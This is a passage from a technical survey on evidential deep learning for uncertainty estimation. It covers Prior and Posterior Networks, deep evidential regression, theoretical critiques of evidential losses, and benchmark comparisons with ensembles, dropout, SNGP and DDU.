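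An experiment in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) fits this account. Yoon and Kim trained an evidential network on clear and deliberately ambiguous digits, then tested it on pictures of clothing. The network's epistemic uncertainty on the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with its epistemic uncertainty on the clothing. Yoon and Kim suspect that the Dirichlet is too rigid. They replace it with a flexible Dirichlet, a mixture that can have several peaks and so can represent "probably a cat or probably a dog" without putting the density halfway between. Their version separated the groups much better, but it also drops the KL penalty and adds spectral normalization, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

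Sensoy and colleagues tested their network on letters after training it on digits, and on five classes of CIFAR-10 after training it on the other five. In both tests, its predictions for the unfamiliar images had higher entropy than those of an ordinary network, dropout or an ensemble. They measured the entropy of the mean prediction so that they could score every method the same way, including softmax classifiers. The results therefore support the training method more than the use of vacuity as a score.

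Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential network on petal measurements from three species of iris and tested it away from the training data. For a point far from all three species, the network gave an almost flat Dirichlet, while 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout predictions leaned towards two of the species. For a point in an empty area between two species, however, the evidential network concentrated on one of them. The training method does not control the evidence where there are no training examples, so whether the Dirichlet is flat there depends on how the network extrapolates.

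### Prior Networks: teaching with unfamiliar examples

Malinin and Gales control the evidence outside the training domain by giving the network examples from outside. Their Prior Network learns to match two kinds of target. For a familiar input, the target is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the correct class. For an OOD input, it is the flat Dirichlet. The loss adds the two divergences:

L = E_familiar[KL(Dir(α̂) ‖ Dir(α(x)))] + E_OOD[KL(Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α(x)))]

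Here α̂ is the sharp target and α(x) is the network's output. The researcher chooses the concentration of the sharp target. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. They also shifted a little probability to the wrong classes, because a target exactly at the corner is hard to learn. With three classes, a concentration of 100 and a shift of 1% to each wrong class, the target for a cat is (98, 1, 1), where the 98 comes from these settings and not from counting anything.

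Malinin and Gales need such targets because ordinary training does not determine the concentration S. If αₖ is the exponential of the kth logit, the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding 2 to every logit then multiplies every αₖ, and so S, by about 7.4, but the softmax output and the cross-entropy loss stay the same.

Malinin and Gales call the spread of the Dirichlet "distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty due to a mismatch between the test input and the training data. Their framework separates this from uncertainty about the network's weights, which they leave out by using a single set of weights, as the other evidential methods here do.

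The OOD examples for the digit network were synthetic images from a simple generative model, adjusted to produce images at the edge of the training domain. The CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100 as its OOD training data. It then separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 90.8% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. With Tiny ImageNet, which is more like CIFAR-10, the figures were 94.6% and 88.7%. Training on one outside dataset therefore helped with others, although CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet probably contain some similar images.

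The Prior Network's advantage was clearest when Malinin and Gales added strong noise to the digits so that the classes overlapped. The AUROC for detecting characters from other alphabets fell from 98.8% to 58.4% when the score was an ordinary network's softmax entropy. With the Prior Network's differential entropy it was still 99.8%, because that score stayed low for noisy digits. With the Prior Network's mutual information it fell to 22.3%, which is worse than chance, so the result depends on the choice of score as well as the training.

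A Prior Network can also learn from an ensemble. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes this distillation as a way to keep an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates in a single model. Distillation replaces the hand-set targets with the actual disagreement among the ensemble's networks, but it requires training the ensemble first.

### Posterior Networks: counting with a density

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) raises four objections to Prior Networks. OOD data are rarely available before deployment, and no finite collection can represent everything outside the training domain. A Prior Network can also give any unfamiliar input an arbitrarily large concentration, because nothing limits the total evidence. It can also predict parameters below 1, which push the density towards the edges of the triangle. A Dirichlet with parameters (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) favours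 lists in which one class has nearly all the probability, so its parameters do not behave like counts of observations.

The Posterior Network replaces free-floating evidence with a density. It has two trainable parts. An encoder maps the input to a short hidden state z, and a normalizing flow estimates the density P(z | c) of each class c there. A normalizing flow reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through invertible steps that keep the total probability at one. The parameters are

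α_c = 1 + N_c · P(z | c)

where N_c is the number of training examples of class c. Suppose that there are 1,000 examples of each animal. A hidden state with a density of 0.027 under "cat" and almost zero under the others gets (28, 1, 1). With a density of 0.009 under every class, it gets (10, 10, 10), and where all densities are zero it gets (1, 1, 1).

Because each density integrates to one, the evidence for "cat" totals exactly 1,000 over the whole hidden space. Placing more of it near the training examples of cats leaves less elsewhere, so the network can learn to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs without seeing any during training. The training loss is the expected cross-entropy minus 10⁻⁵ times the entropy of the Dirichlet. The entropy term favours a flatter Dirichlet where the fit doesn't suffer.

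The pseudo-counts still depend on the scale of the hidden space. Stretching a six-dimensional space by a factor of two in every direction divides all densities by 64, so the 27 units of evidence for "cat" drop to 0.4 and the vacuity rises from 0.1 to 0.88. Charpentier and colleagues normalize the encoder's output, which partly fixes its scale and made their training more stable. The limit on total evidence also applies only to the hidden space. If feature collapse maps a foreign image to the same place as the training cats, the image receives the same evidence for "cat" as they do.

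The density accounts for most of the method's success at detection. On tabular sensor data with two of 11 classes left out of training, the Posterior Network detected the missing classes with an AUPR of 88.7%, compared with 31.2% without the flow. Fitting the flow to an already trained encoder gave 71.8%, so training the two together helped.

Charpentier and colleagues also compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, with Japanese characters and clothing as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUPR.

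| Method | OOD data in training | Japanese characters | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | Random noise | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| Prior Network | Clothing | 78.1% | 100.0% |
| Posterior Network | None | 94.6% | 97.2% |

Random noise is a weak substitute for the real photographs that Malinin and Gales used for CIFAR-10, so a Prior Network can do better than the top row shows. The middle row is a fairer test, and it supports the objection that training on one kind of unfamiliar image doesn't teach a network to recognize another. But the Posterior Network's advantage may not hold on larger problems. Charpentier and colleagues used datasets with at most 11 classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000, the *probly* benchmark found that the Posterior Network and the network of Sensoy and colleagues were both among the worst methods at detecting clearly unfamiliar images, and both did worse than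 an ordinary network at selective prediction.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

Evidential methods can also predict a quantity, such as a temperature. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that the target y comes from a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, and train a network to output four parameters (γ, ν, α and β) that define a distribution over that mean and variance. The prediction is γ, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)), so ν acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the mean. With γ = 20, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, the prediction is 20, the aleatoric variance 4 and the epistemic variance 1. The loss measures fit by the negative log-likelihood of y under a Student-t distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian). It also includes a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α),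 which reduces the evidence where the error is large. The method needs no OOD data. However, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the fit does not determine all four parameters. Changing ν to 1 and β to 5 in the example leaves the Student-t distribution unchanged but raises the epistemic variance from 1 to 2.5. The penalty is then lower for the smaller ν whenever there is any error. In their experiments, the epistemic score mostly reflected how quickly the network had fitted each part of the data, so they treat it as a heuristic whose relative changes can be informative but whose size has no standard statistical meaning.

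## Do evidential losses measure lack of knowledge?

Classification datasets usually give one class label per example. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that a network cannot learn from such labels how certain it should be about its own probabilities. They distinguish three levels. For a coin, the first level is an outcome, such as heads. The second is the probability of heads. The third is a distribution over the possible values of that probability, which describes the knowledge of whoever is estimating it. The Dirichlet that an evidential network outputs belongs to the third level.

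An ordinary classifier predicts probabilities and learns from outcomes, which works because strictly proper scoring rules reward predicting the true probability. An evidential network learns from the same outcomes but predicts a distribution over probabilities. Estimating that distribution in the usual statistical way would require a sample of probabilities drawn from it. Bengs and colleagues point out that no such sample can exist, because a coin, for example, has a single, fixed probability of heads.

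### Scoring a distribution against one toss

A Beta distribution is a Dirichlet with two classes, so it can represent beliefs about a coin's probability of landing heads. Suppose that probability is 0.7. Someone who starts from the flat Beta(1, 1) and then sees six heads and two tails should end up with Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

Sensoy and colleagues and the Posterior Network both compute an ordinary loss for every possible probability and average it over the distribution. With the logarithmic loss, Beta(7, 3) costs ψ(10) − ψ(7) = 0.379 after heads and ψ(10) − ψ(3) = 1.329 after tails. Its long-run average is

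0.7 × 0.379 + 0.3 × 1.329 = 0.664

A point mass, which puts all the probability on exactly 0.7, has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 after heads and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 after tails, or 0.611 on average. The person who reports justified doubt therefore has a higher loss than someone who claims to know the coin's probability of heads exactly. Beta(70, 30) falls in between, at 0.616.

The same holds for any convex loss, including the Brier score. The loss of the average probability is at most the average of the losses, so spreading the distribution around its mean never lowers the average loss. Bengs and colleagues prove that the best distribution is a point mass, whatever the number of tosses. After a single toss that lands heads, the best distribution expresses complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

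Other evidential methods, including deep evidential regression, apply the loss to the mean prediction. Beta(7, 3) has a mean of 0.7, so its loss is now 0.611, the same as the point mass. Beta(0.7, 0.3) and Beta(7000, 3000) have the same mean and therefore the same loss. The data determine the ratio of the two parameters but not their sum, the concentration, so the spread is not identifiable.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends both results beyond coins. It calls averaging outside the loss "outer" minimization and averaging inside it "inner" minimization. Inner minimization leaves the spread undetermined for Dirichlets and for the four-parameter distribution used in evidential regression. It does determine the spread when a network predicts counts, such as the number of visitors per hour, through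 a Gamma distribution over the average rate. But it chooses the spread that best matches how much the counts vary, which is a property of the visitors, not of the network's knowledge.

### What the penalty changes

Evidential losses add a penalty, usually λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. It rules out the point mass, because the divergence of a point mass is infinite. For the averaged logarithmic loss, the optimum has a simple form. If η is the list of true class probabilities, here (0.7, 0.3), and Q is the reported distribution, then the expected loss is

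−Σₖ ηₖ E[ln pₖ] + λ KL(Q ‖ flat) = λ KL(Q ‖ Dir(1 + η/λ)) + constant

A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best report is Dir(1 + η/λ). For the coin, this gives the following.

| λ | Best report | Mean | Standard deviation | Tosses that would justify this spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.13 | 12 |
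| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.70 | 0.045 | 102 |
| 0.001 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.70 | 0.014 | 1,002 |

The last column gives the number of tosses after which the observed share of heads would vary this much between series. The actual number of tosses does not appear in the formula. With λ = 0.1, the best report after a million tosses is about Beta(8, 4). After one toss that lands heads, it is Beta(11, 1), which is narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

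Setting λ to about one over the number of tosses would produce a reasonable spread, and Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ shrink as the data grow. They object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. In a classifier, a single λ also applies to every region of the input space, so a network trained on 5,000 photographs of cats and 50 of lynxes has the same target concentration for both, although it should be much less certain about lynxes.

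The spread also depends on the coin. With λ = 1, the best report for a fair coin is Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is nearly flat, even if the learner knows the coin is fair. Predicting exactly 0.5 is only slightly better than drawing a prediction at random, and the gain is smaller than the penalty for reporting a narrow distribution. Bengs and colleagues suggest reading a flat report in this situation as "knowing the prediction does not matter".

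Their formal results assume that an acceptable loss meets two requirements. First, the expected uncertainty must never rise as the sample grows, and must fall at some point. Second, the distribution must shrink to a point mass at the truth in the limit. They argue that a large λ violates the second requirement and a small λ the first, and concede that neither proof might cover some values in between. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in these proofs, which take the differential entropy of a point mass to be zero when it is minus infinity. The conclusion still holds for the logarithmic loss, because by the formula above every fixed λ leaves a distribution of fixed width, which violates the second requirement.

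The simulations in the 2022 paper support only part of this. They confirm that λ strongly affects the reported uncertainty, but they also show uncertainty shrinking with more data. Bengs and colleagues tossed simulated coins up to 100,000 times and looked for the distribution with the lowest penalized Brier loss. With λ = 0.00001, it was a point mass after ten tosses. With λ = 0.1 and a fair coin, its entropy fell from 7.4 bits after ten tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, where a flat distribution has about 10 bits. The reported entropies match a calculation that adds up the losses of all the tosses but applies the penalty only once. For λ = 0.1 and 1,000 tosses, both give 4.87 bits. Evidential networks apply the penalty to every example, as Bengs and colleagues stress, and the shrinkage then disappears.

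### Could a better loss exist?

These results leave open whether some other loss would do better. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) address this question by extending scoring rules to distributions over probabilities. Suppose a learner believes Q and reports Q̂. Its expected loss is the average loss of Q̂ over outcomes generated by drawing a probability p from Q and then an outcome from p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every Q, only Q̂ = Q minimizes this expected loss.

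No loss can achieve this, because the chance of each outcome under this procedure is the mean of Q. A person who holds Beta(7, 3) and another who holds Beta(700, 300) both expect heads 70% of the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. The two people therefore have the same best report, and at least one of them has no reason to prefer an honest one.

Bengs and colleagues prove theorems about two groups of losses. Losses in the first group are lower whenever the mean probability of the observed outcome is higher, and they tend to produce peaked reports. Losses in the second group favour flatter reports, and include those with a strong penalty towards the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues note that the two groups don't cover every possible loss, and claim only that there "seems" to be no suitable one. The theorem for the first group is too strong as worded. That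 group includes the Brier score of the mean, under which no report beats an honest one. However, every other report with the same mean ties with the honest one, so the score still gives no incentive to report the spread honestly.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at the top level has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences the amount of uncertainty. This rules out learning to represent epistemic uncertainty solely by minimizing a loss on individual labels, but it doesn't rule out representing it with a single network.

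### One target for many methods

Evidential methods come with different justifications, such as subjective logic, variational inference and Bayesian updating of beliefs. Shen and colleagues show that much of this variety disappears in the training objective. For an example with label y, most of the losses measure how far the network's Dirichlet is from a fixed target, which adds ν units of evidence for class y to the flat Dirichlet:

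KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1 + ν·[class y])), with ν = 1/λ

The Posterior Network has the same loss as a later Prior Network that reverses the direction of the KL divergence in the 2018 version, except that Prior Networks also use examples from outside the training domain. The λ in the Posterior Network's loss is the reciprocal of the hand-set concentration in the Prior Network's loss.

The output that minimizes the loss, averaged over the labels an input x can have, is Dir(1 + νη(x)), the same formula as for the coin. The Posterior Network uses λ = 10⁻⁵, so its target for every training input has 100,000 units of evidence, regardless of the dataset's size. The network's density limits the total evidence available but doesn't change the target.

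The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also leads to a fixed target, though one without a simple formula. Shen and colleagues analyse a version in which the penalty applies to the whole Dirichlet, but the original penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class. If an input always has the same label, that evidence can then grow without limit, and the optimum is again a point mass.

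To check the theory on real images, Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size and measured the mutual information on a fixed test set. Accuracy rose with more data, but the mutual information, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant. The aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the labels, varied with λ. It also varies with λ in the coin example, where the true entropy is 0.611 but the average entropy under the best report is 0.54 for λ = 1 and 0.60 for λ = 0.1.

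Yet these methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based detectors, which are ordinary classifiers trained with an extra loss term on the "energy", the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The term lowers the energy on familiar inputs and raises it on unfamiliar ones. If the Dirichlet parameters are exponentiated logits, their sum is the concentration S, and the energy is −ln S. Training S toward about ν on familiar inputs and K on unfamiliar ones therefore has practically the same effect. On this view, the Dirichlet is a convenient way to write down an OOD detector, and its spread doesn't measure how much the model knows.

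The effect of λ fits this interpretation. Shen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with four values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested on four sets of unfamiliar images. Smaller values consistently gave a higher average AUROC. A smaller λ raises the evidence the network is trained to report from the same data. This is hard to interpret as greater knowledge, but it would help a detector by giving the network a larger gap to learn between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

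The training objective covers unfamiliar inputs only if the training data include them. Otherwise, detecting them still depends on how the network extrapolates. Shen and colleagues also found no clear benefit from the additions meant to control this extrapolation. Training with unfamiliar examples was sensitive to the architecture, and density models could do poorly even with hidden states of moderate dimension.

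### Checking against retrained networks

A network's uncertainty estimate can be checked without knowing a true value if we decide what it should represent. Jürgens and colleagues propose the variation in predictions that comes from the training data. They repeatedly draw a new training set and train an ordinary network on it, then use the distribution of the networks' predictions at an input as the reference. They don't regard this reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimizer, but they argue that an evidential network with matching choices should come close to it.

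Their main experiment uses one input feature x and two classes. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, where the probability of class 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. They trained 100 ordinary networks to get the reference distribution, and evidential networks of the same size on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. They then compared the distributions at 100 points between 0 and 1, so half the range had no training data.

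With outer minimization and no penalty, the intervals were so narrow that they implied near certainty. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. Jürgens and colleagues repeated the comparison with six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, using the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance stayed relatively large in both halves of the range, so tuning λ did not solve the problem.

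They explain this with an "uncertainty budget". Minimizing a penalized loss is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over all training examples at a level set by λ. The network can learn how to distribute this total among the examples but not how large it should be.

A second experiment tested whether the mathematical optimum matters for real training, which rarely reaches it. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks from different random weights on the same 1,000 examples, for up to 15,000 epochs. With outer minimization, the two Beta parameters were still growing at the end, as expected if the optimum is a point mass. The reported certainty therefore depended on when training stopped. With inner minimization, the parameters varied widely between runs, as expected if the data do not determine them. The penalty slowed the growth in the first case and reduced the variation in the second.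 The setting is small, and its simplicity makes a reference possible, but both failures appeared as the theory predicts.

### The regression case

Deep evidential regression applies its loss to the mean prediction, which explains why Meinert and colleagues found that the fit does not determine all its parameters. In the earlier example, with variances of 4 and 1, every choice of ν and β that fits equally well has a total variance of 5 if γ and α stay fixed:

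aleatoric = 5ν/(1 + ν), and epistemic = 5/(1 + ν)

The data determine the total of 5, and ν determines only how it is split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On its own, the penalty that Amini and colleagues add would push ν towards zero and count nearly all of the 5 as epistemic. How far training lowers ν varies from region to region, which fits the link to fitting speed that Meinert and colleagues observed. Jürgens and colleagues add that the spread of the full distribution depends on both ν and α, although ν alone serves as the evidence for the mean.

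The penalty can also harm learning. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies areas of high predicted uncertainty where the gradient shrinks to zero, so the network cannot learn from the examples there. Adding another regularization term solves this problem, but ν still has no meaning that can be checked against data.

### How well the replies work

The simplest defense of evidential losses is that a score can be useful without having the right size. OOD detection needs only a higher score for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the strong results of evidential methods there. They suspect that the scores behave like density estimates on the hidden states, though they say this needs more research. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) openly take this position in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*,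 citing the view of Meinert and colleagues that evidential learning is a useful heuristic. Their model predicts clicks on search results as the product of two probabilities, that a user looks at a position and that the item there is attractive, with a Beta distribution for each. They prove that their own objective is highest when every Beta collapses to a point mass, so they use an entropy term to keep the distributions spread out.

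This reply accepts the objection and defends only the ranking, which also has limits. At the optimum, all training inputs have the same vacuity, so the common cats and the rare lynxes would tie. The ranking may still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested for each application.

Yoon and Kim describe several variants of the method of Sensoy and colleagues. R-EDL makes the prior, which the original fixes at 1 for each class, a tunable setting. It also drops the variance term from the squared error, so the loss no longer rewards extra evidence that leaves the mean unchanged. But the loss now depends only on the mean, so the objection becomes that it leaves the spread of the Dirichlet undetermined, rather than that it favors a point mass. I-EDL accounts for different levels of data uncertainty using Fisher information, a measure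 of how much can be learned about a parameter from an observation. It still scores a Dirichlet against one label, so the 2023 argument applies to it too.

Density-aware evidential deep learning (DAEDL) uses the density of an input's hidden state when it makes a prediction. This encourages the evidence to fall for inputs far from the training data, which the loss alone does not do. Its performance on unfamiliar inputs depends on the quality of the density estimate and the hidden states. The method also doesn't determine how much evidence a familiar input should have.

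**The flexible Dirichlet.** Yoon and Kim's own variant, F-EDL, predicts a mixture of Dirichlets:

Σₖ qₖ Dir(α + τ·[class k])

Here the weights qₖ add up to one, and τ sets how far apart the peaks are. The loss is the expected squared error under the mixture plus the squared error of the weights q. The table gives each variant's AUPR, in percent, for separating familiar images from house numbers in Yoon and Kim's comparison, with the familiar images as the positive class.

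| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.4 | 71.8 |
| Original evidential network | 79.1 | 56.2 |
| I-EDL | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| R-EDL | 85.0 | 61.8 |
| DAEDL | 85.5 | 72.1 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 75.4 |

The ranking improves with each variant on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 three of the five evidential methods do worse than dropout. The original network was also only 46% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 66% for dropout.

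Yoon and Kim also repeated the test that Shen and colleagues used, with 500 to 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10. The epistemic uncertainty of F-EDL fell steadily as the training set grew, while the original method and DAEDL showed no consistent trend. This is an improvement, but the theoretical objection remains, because the expected squared error is still lowest for a point mass and nothing in the loss penalizes one. The steady fall must therefore come from the architecture and the course of training. It also doesn't show that the uncertainty is the right size for any given number of training images. Yoon and Kim write that the method still relies on external regularization to control epistemic uncertainty.

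**Distillation** trains an evidential network to match an ensemble. This answers the objection directly, because the training targets are probabilities, the missing middle level, instead of outcomes. If five networks give the coin probabilities of 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.78, a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is about Beta(47, 20). The spread of the networks' probabilities determines the spread of this distribution, so if the networks agree more closely as the data grow, the uncertainty shrinks.

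Earlier methods took the distillation targets from an ensemble or from dropout. Shen and colleagues propose the bootstrap, which trains each network on a different random subset of the data and so imitates the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their distilled networks did better than the other evidential methods at OOD detection and selective prediction, especially on CIFAR-100. The bootstrap version's epistemic uncertainty also fell as the data grew, as it should.

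Distillation brings back the need to train several networks. If all of them are confident in the same region without training data, as the ensemble in the two-moons test was, the single network's target is confident there too. If the targets exist only for training inputs, the distilled network's output on an unfamiliar input is again an extrapolation.

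## How accurate are the estimates on images and tabular data?

Most of the evidence for single-pass methods comes from image classification. Liu and colleagues reported that one SNGP network was nearly as well calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 images as an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Mukhoti and colleagues claimed that DDU, which fits one Gaussian per class to the hidden states, detects unfamiliar images as well as an ensemble.

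For the main test, they trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in three other datasets. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AUROC for detecting the other images, both in percent and averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
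| DUQ | 94.6 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 96.0 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU matches the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation. It beats plain softmax entropy by 2.0 to 3.4 points, within the 1 to 5 points that Pearce and colleagues call typical for specialized methods. SNGP did no better than softmax on house numbers. When the training set was CIFAR-100, it did worse than softmax on Tiny ImageNet (78.9% versus 81.5%), while DDU and the ensemble both reached about 83%. These SNGP figures come from the inventors of a competing method, so they may not show SNGP at its best.

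Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of their clear and ambiguous digits. With more data, the density of the hidden states rose and the softmax entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected pattern, since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The evidential networks that Shen and colleagues tested did not show it.

### Do the scores find mistakes?

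In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether single-pass uncertainty scores are higher for wrong predictions than for right ones as images gradually change. They call this calibration, though it depends only on the order of the scores. The usual calibration error doesn't apply to most of the methods because they don't express uncertainty as a probability.

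The tests used four sets of images. Two were the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets with 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. The other two contained street scenes, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. Cityscapes provided real photographs with the same corruptions, and the CARLA driving simulator provided more realistic changes. In CARLA, the network trained on midday scenes and was tested on scenes with heavier rain or with the sun lowered step by step to 5 degrees below the horizon.

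The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating wrong predictions from right ones across all levels of change. MIR trains the hidden state to retain enough information to reconstruct the image, then fits Gaussians to that state as DDU does.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
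| Ensemble of 10 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| MIR | 79.0 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

Dropout and the ensemble did best on the three artificially corrupted sets, followed by SNGP. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy. It does so in three of the columns, but the two are practically tied on CARLA. DDU's density did worse than softmax entropy everywhere, and slightly worse than guessing on CARLA.

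Postels and colleagues think that density scores do badly because hidden states contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is right. Evening light, for example, could make every pixel of a road look unfamiliar even if the network still labels most of them correctly. SNGP's uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities, so it also reflects how close the classes are to each other. The test is somewhat unfair to DDU, because DDU combines the density with softmax entropy and Postels and colleagues scored the density alone. But the ensemble and dropout scores also measured only epistemic uncertainty, and they still found the mistakes.

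Methods that detected unfamiliar images well did not always detect mistakes well. The clearest example is DCU, which first trains the network to recognize altered copies of the same image and then fits Gaussians to the hidden states. After training on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 93.7% for the ensemble. But on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 79.4%, about the same as softmax entropy. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse than softmax entropy.

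DDU failed at both tasks. Its AUROC for house numbers was 66.3%, although Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 97.9% for the same pair of datasets. The networks used by Postels and colleagues were only 88.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for those used by Mukhoti and colleagues, who had also modified their residual network slightly to make it more sensitive to its input. Neither study shows which difference matters, but the gap means that a density score's performance on one network is weak evidence of its performance on another.

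DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100 or on the street scenes. On CIFAR-10, Postels and colleagues chose the weight of its gradient penalty by validation loss, and the best weight was zero, so they ran DUQ without its protection against feature collapse. Validation images come from the same source as the training images, so they can be used to measure how much the penalty reduces accuracy but not how much it helps with unfamiliar inputs.

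The single-pass methods were still faster at prediction than repeated dropout passes. On one graphics processor, a CIFAR-10 prediction took 0.36 milliseconds with an ordinary network, 0.44 with SNGP, 0.49 with DDU and 5.17 with ten dropout passes. SNGP and DDU took about twice as long to train as an ordinary network, and DUQ took three times as long.

### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Finding unfamiliar inputs and finding mistakes are both indirect tests of epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, get around this by generating the labels themselves. They keep the input columns of 13 real tables, with topics such as abalone, concrete and house insurance's close relative, health insurance, and discard the original target column. They then create each task as follows:

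1. Draw a function at random from a known distribution over functions, the prior. This function is the truth that the methods have to learn.
2. Compute its value for a few hundred to a few thousand training rows and add Gaussian noise of known variance.
3. Give each method these rows and let it predict a value, an aleatoric variance and an epistemic variance for other rows.
4. Condition the prior on the same training rows, and draw 1,000 functions that are still plausible given the data.

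The plausible functions define the correct answer. If their values at input x have mean m(x) and variance v(x), the noise variance is s(x), and the method predicts ŷ(x), then its expected squared error is

s(x) + v(x) + (ŷ(x) − m(x))²

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty and the other two make up the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the plausible functions average 10 at some input with a variance of 1, the noise variance is 4 and the network predicts 12. The epistemic uncertainty is 1 + 2² = 5, and adding the noise variance gives an expected squared error of 9. A method that reports only how much the plausible functions vary would give 1 and leave out the error from the network predicting 12 instead of 10.

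The functions come from three priors: a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 decision trees, which gives functions with sudden steps, and a small neural network with random weights. The noise is constant, rises steadily in one direction, peaks in two separate regions or jumps at a boundary. The training rows either cover the whole range of inputs or leave out the fifth of the rows furthest from the centre. Combining these options with 13 tables gives 312 tasks, and Wizgall and colleagues ran each with ten random seeds. In a check of the reference, the true function lay inside the central 90% range of the plausible functions about 90% of the time for all three priors.

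They tested 17 methods, including linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each method separately for every task, judging it on its total predicted variance so that no split into aleatoric and epistemic parts had an advantage. The main score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the inputs correctly by uncertainty and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one.

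Rank correlations with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A regression version of SNGP, with an added output for the noise variance, reached 0.65. Only methods that apply a Gaussian process directly to the inputs did about as well, so SNGP shows no clear advantage over a good Gaussian process on small tables. Deep kernel learning, which like SNGP puts a Gaussian process on a network's hidden states, reached only 0.38.

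The two worst methods were the evidential network and DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the main network's errors. The evidential network was the regression version by Amini and colleagues, so the result does not directly cover Dirichlet classifiers. Wizgall and colleagues trace its weakness to the training penalty, which lowers the evidence ν in proportion to the prediction error. Errors are larger where the data are noisier, so the penalty lowers ν more there, on average twice as strongly if the noise has twice the standard deviation. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so noise inflates the epistemic estimate. The two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.57, while the true correlation was 0.21. In a version built from decision trees, the correlation was 1.00, so the two estimates ranked the inputs identically.

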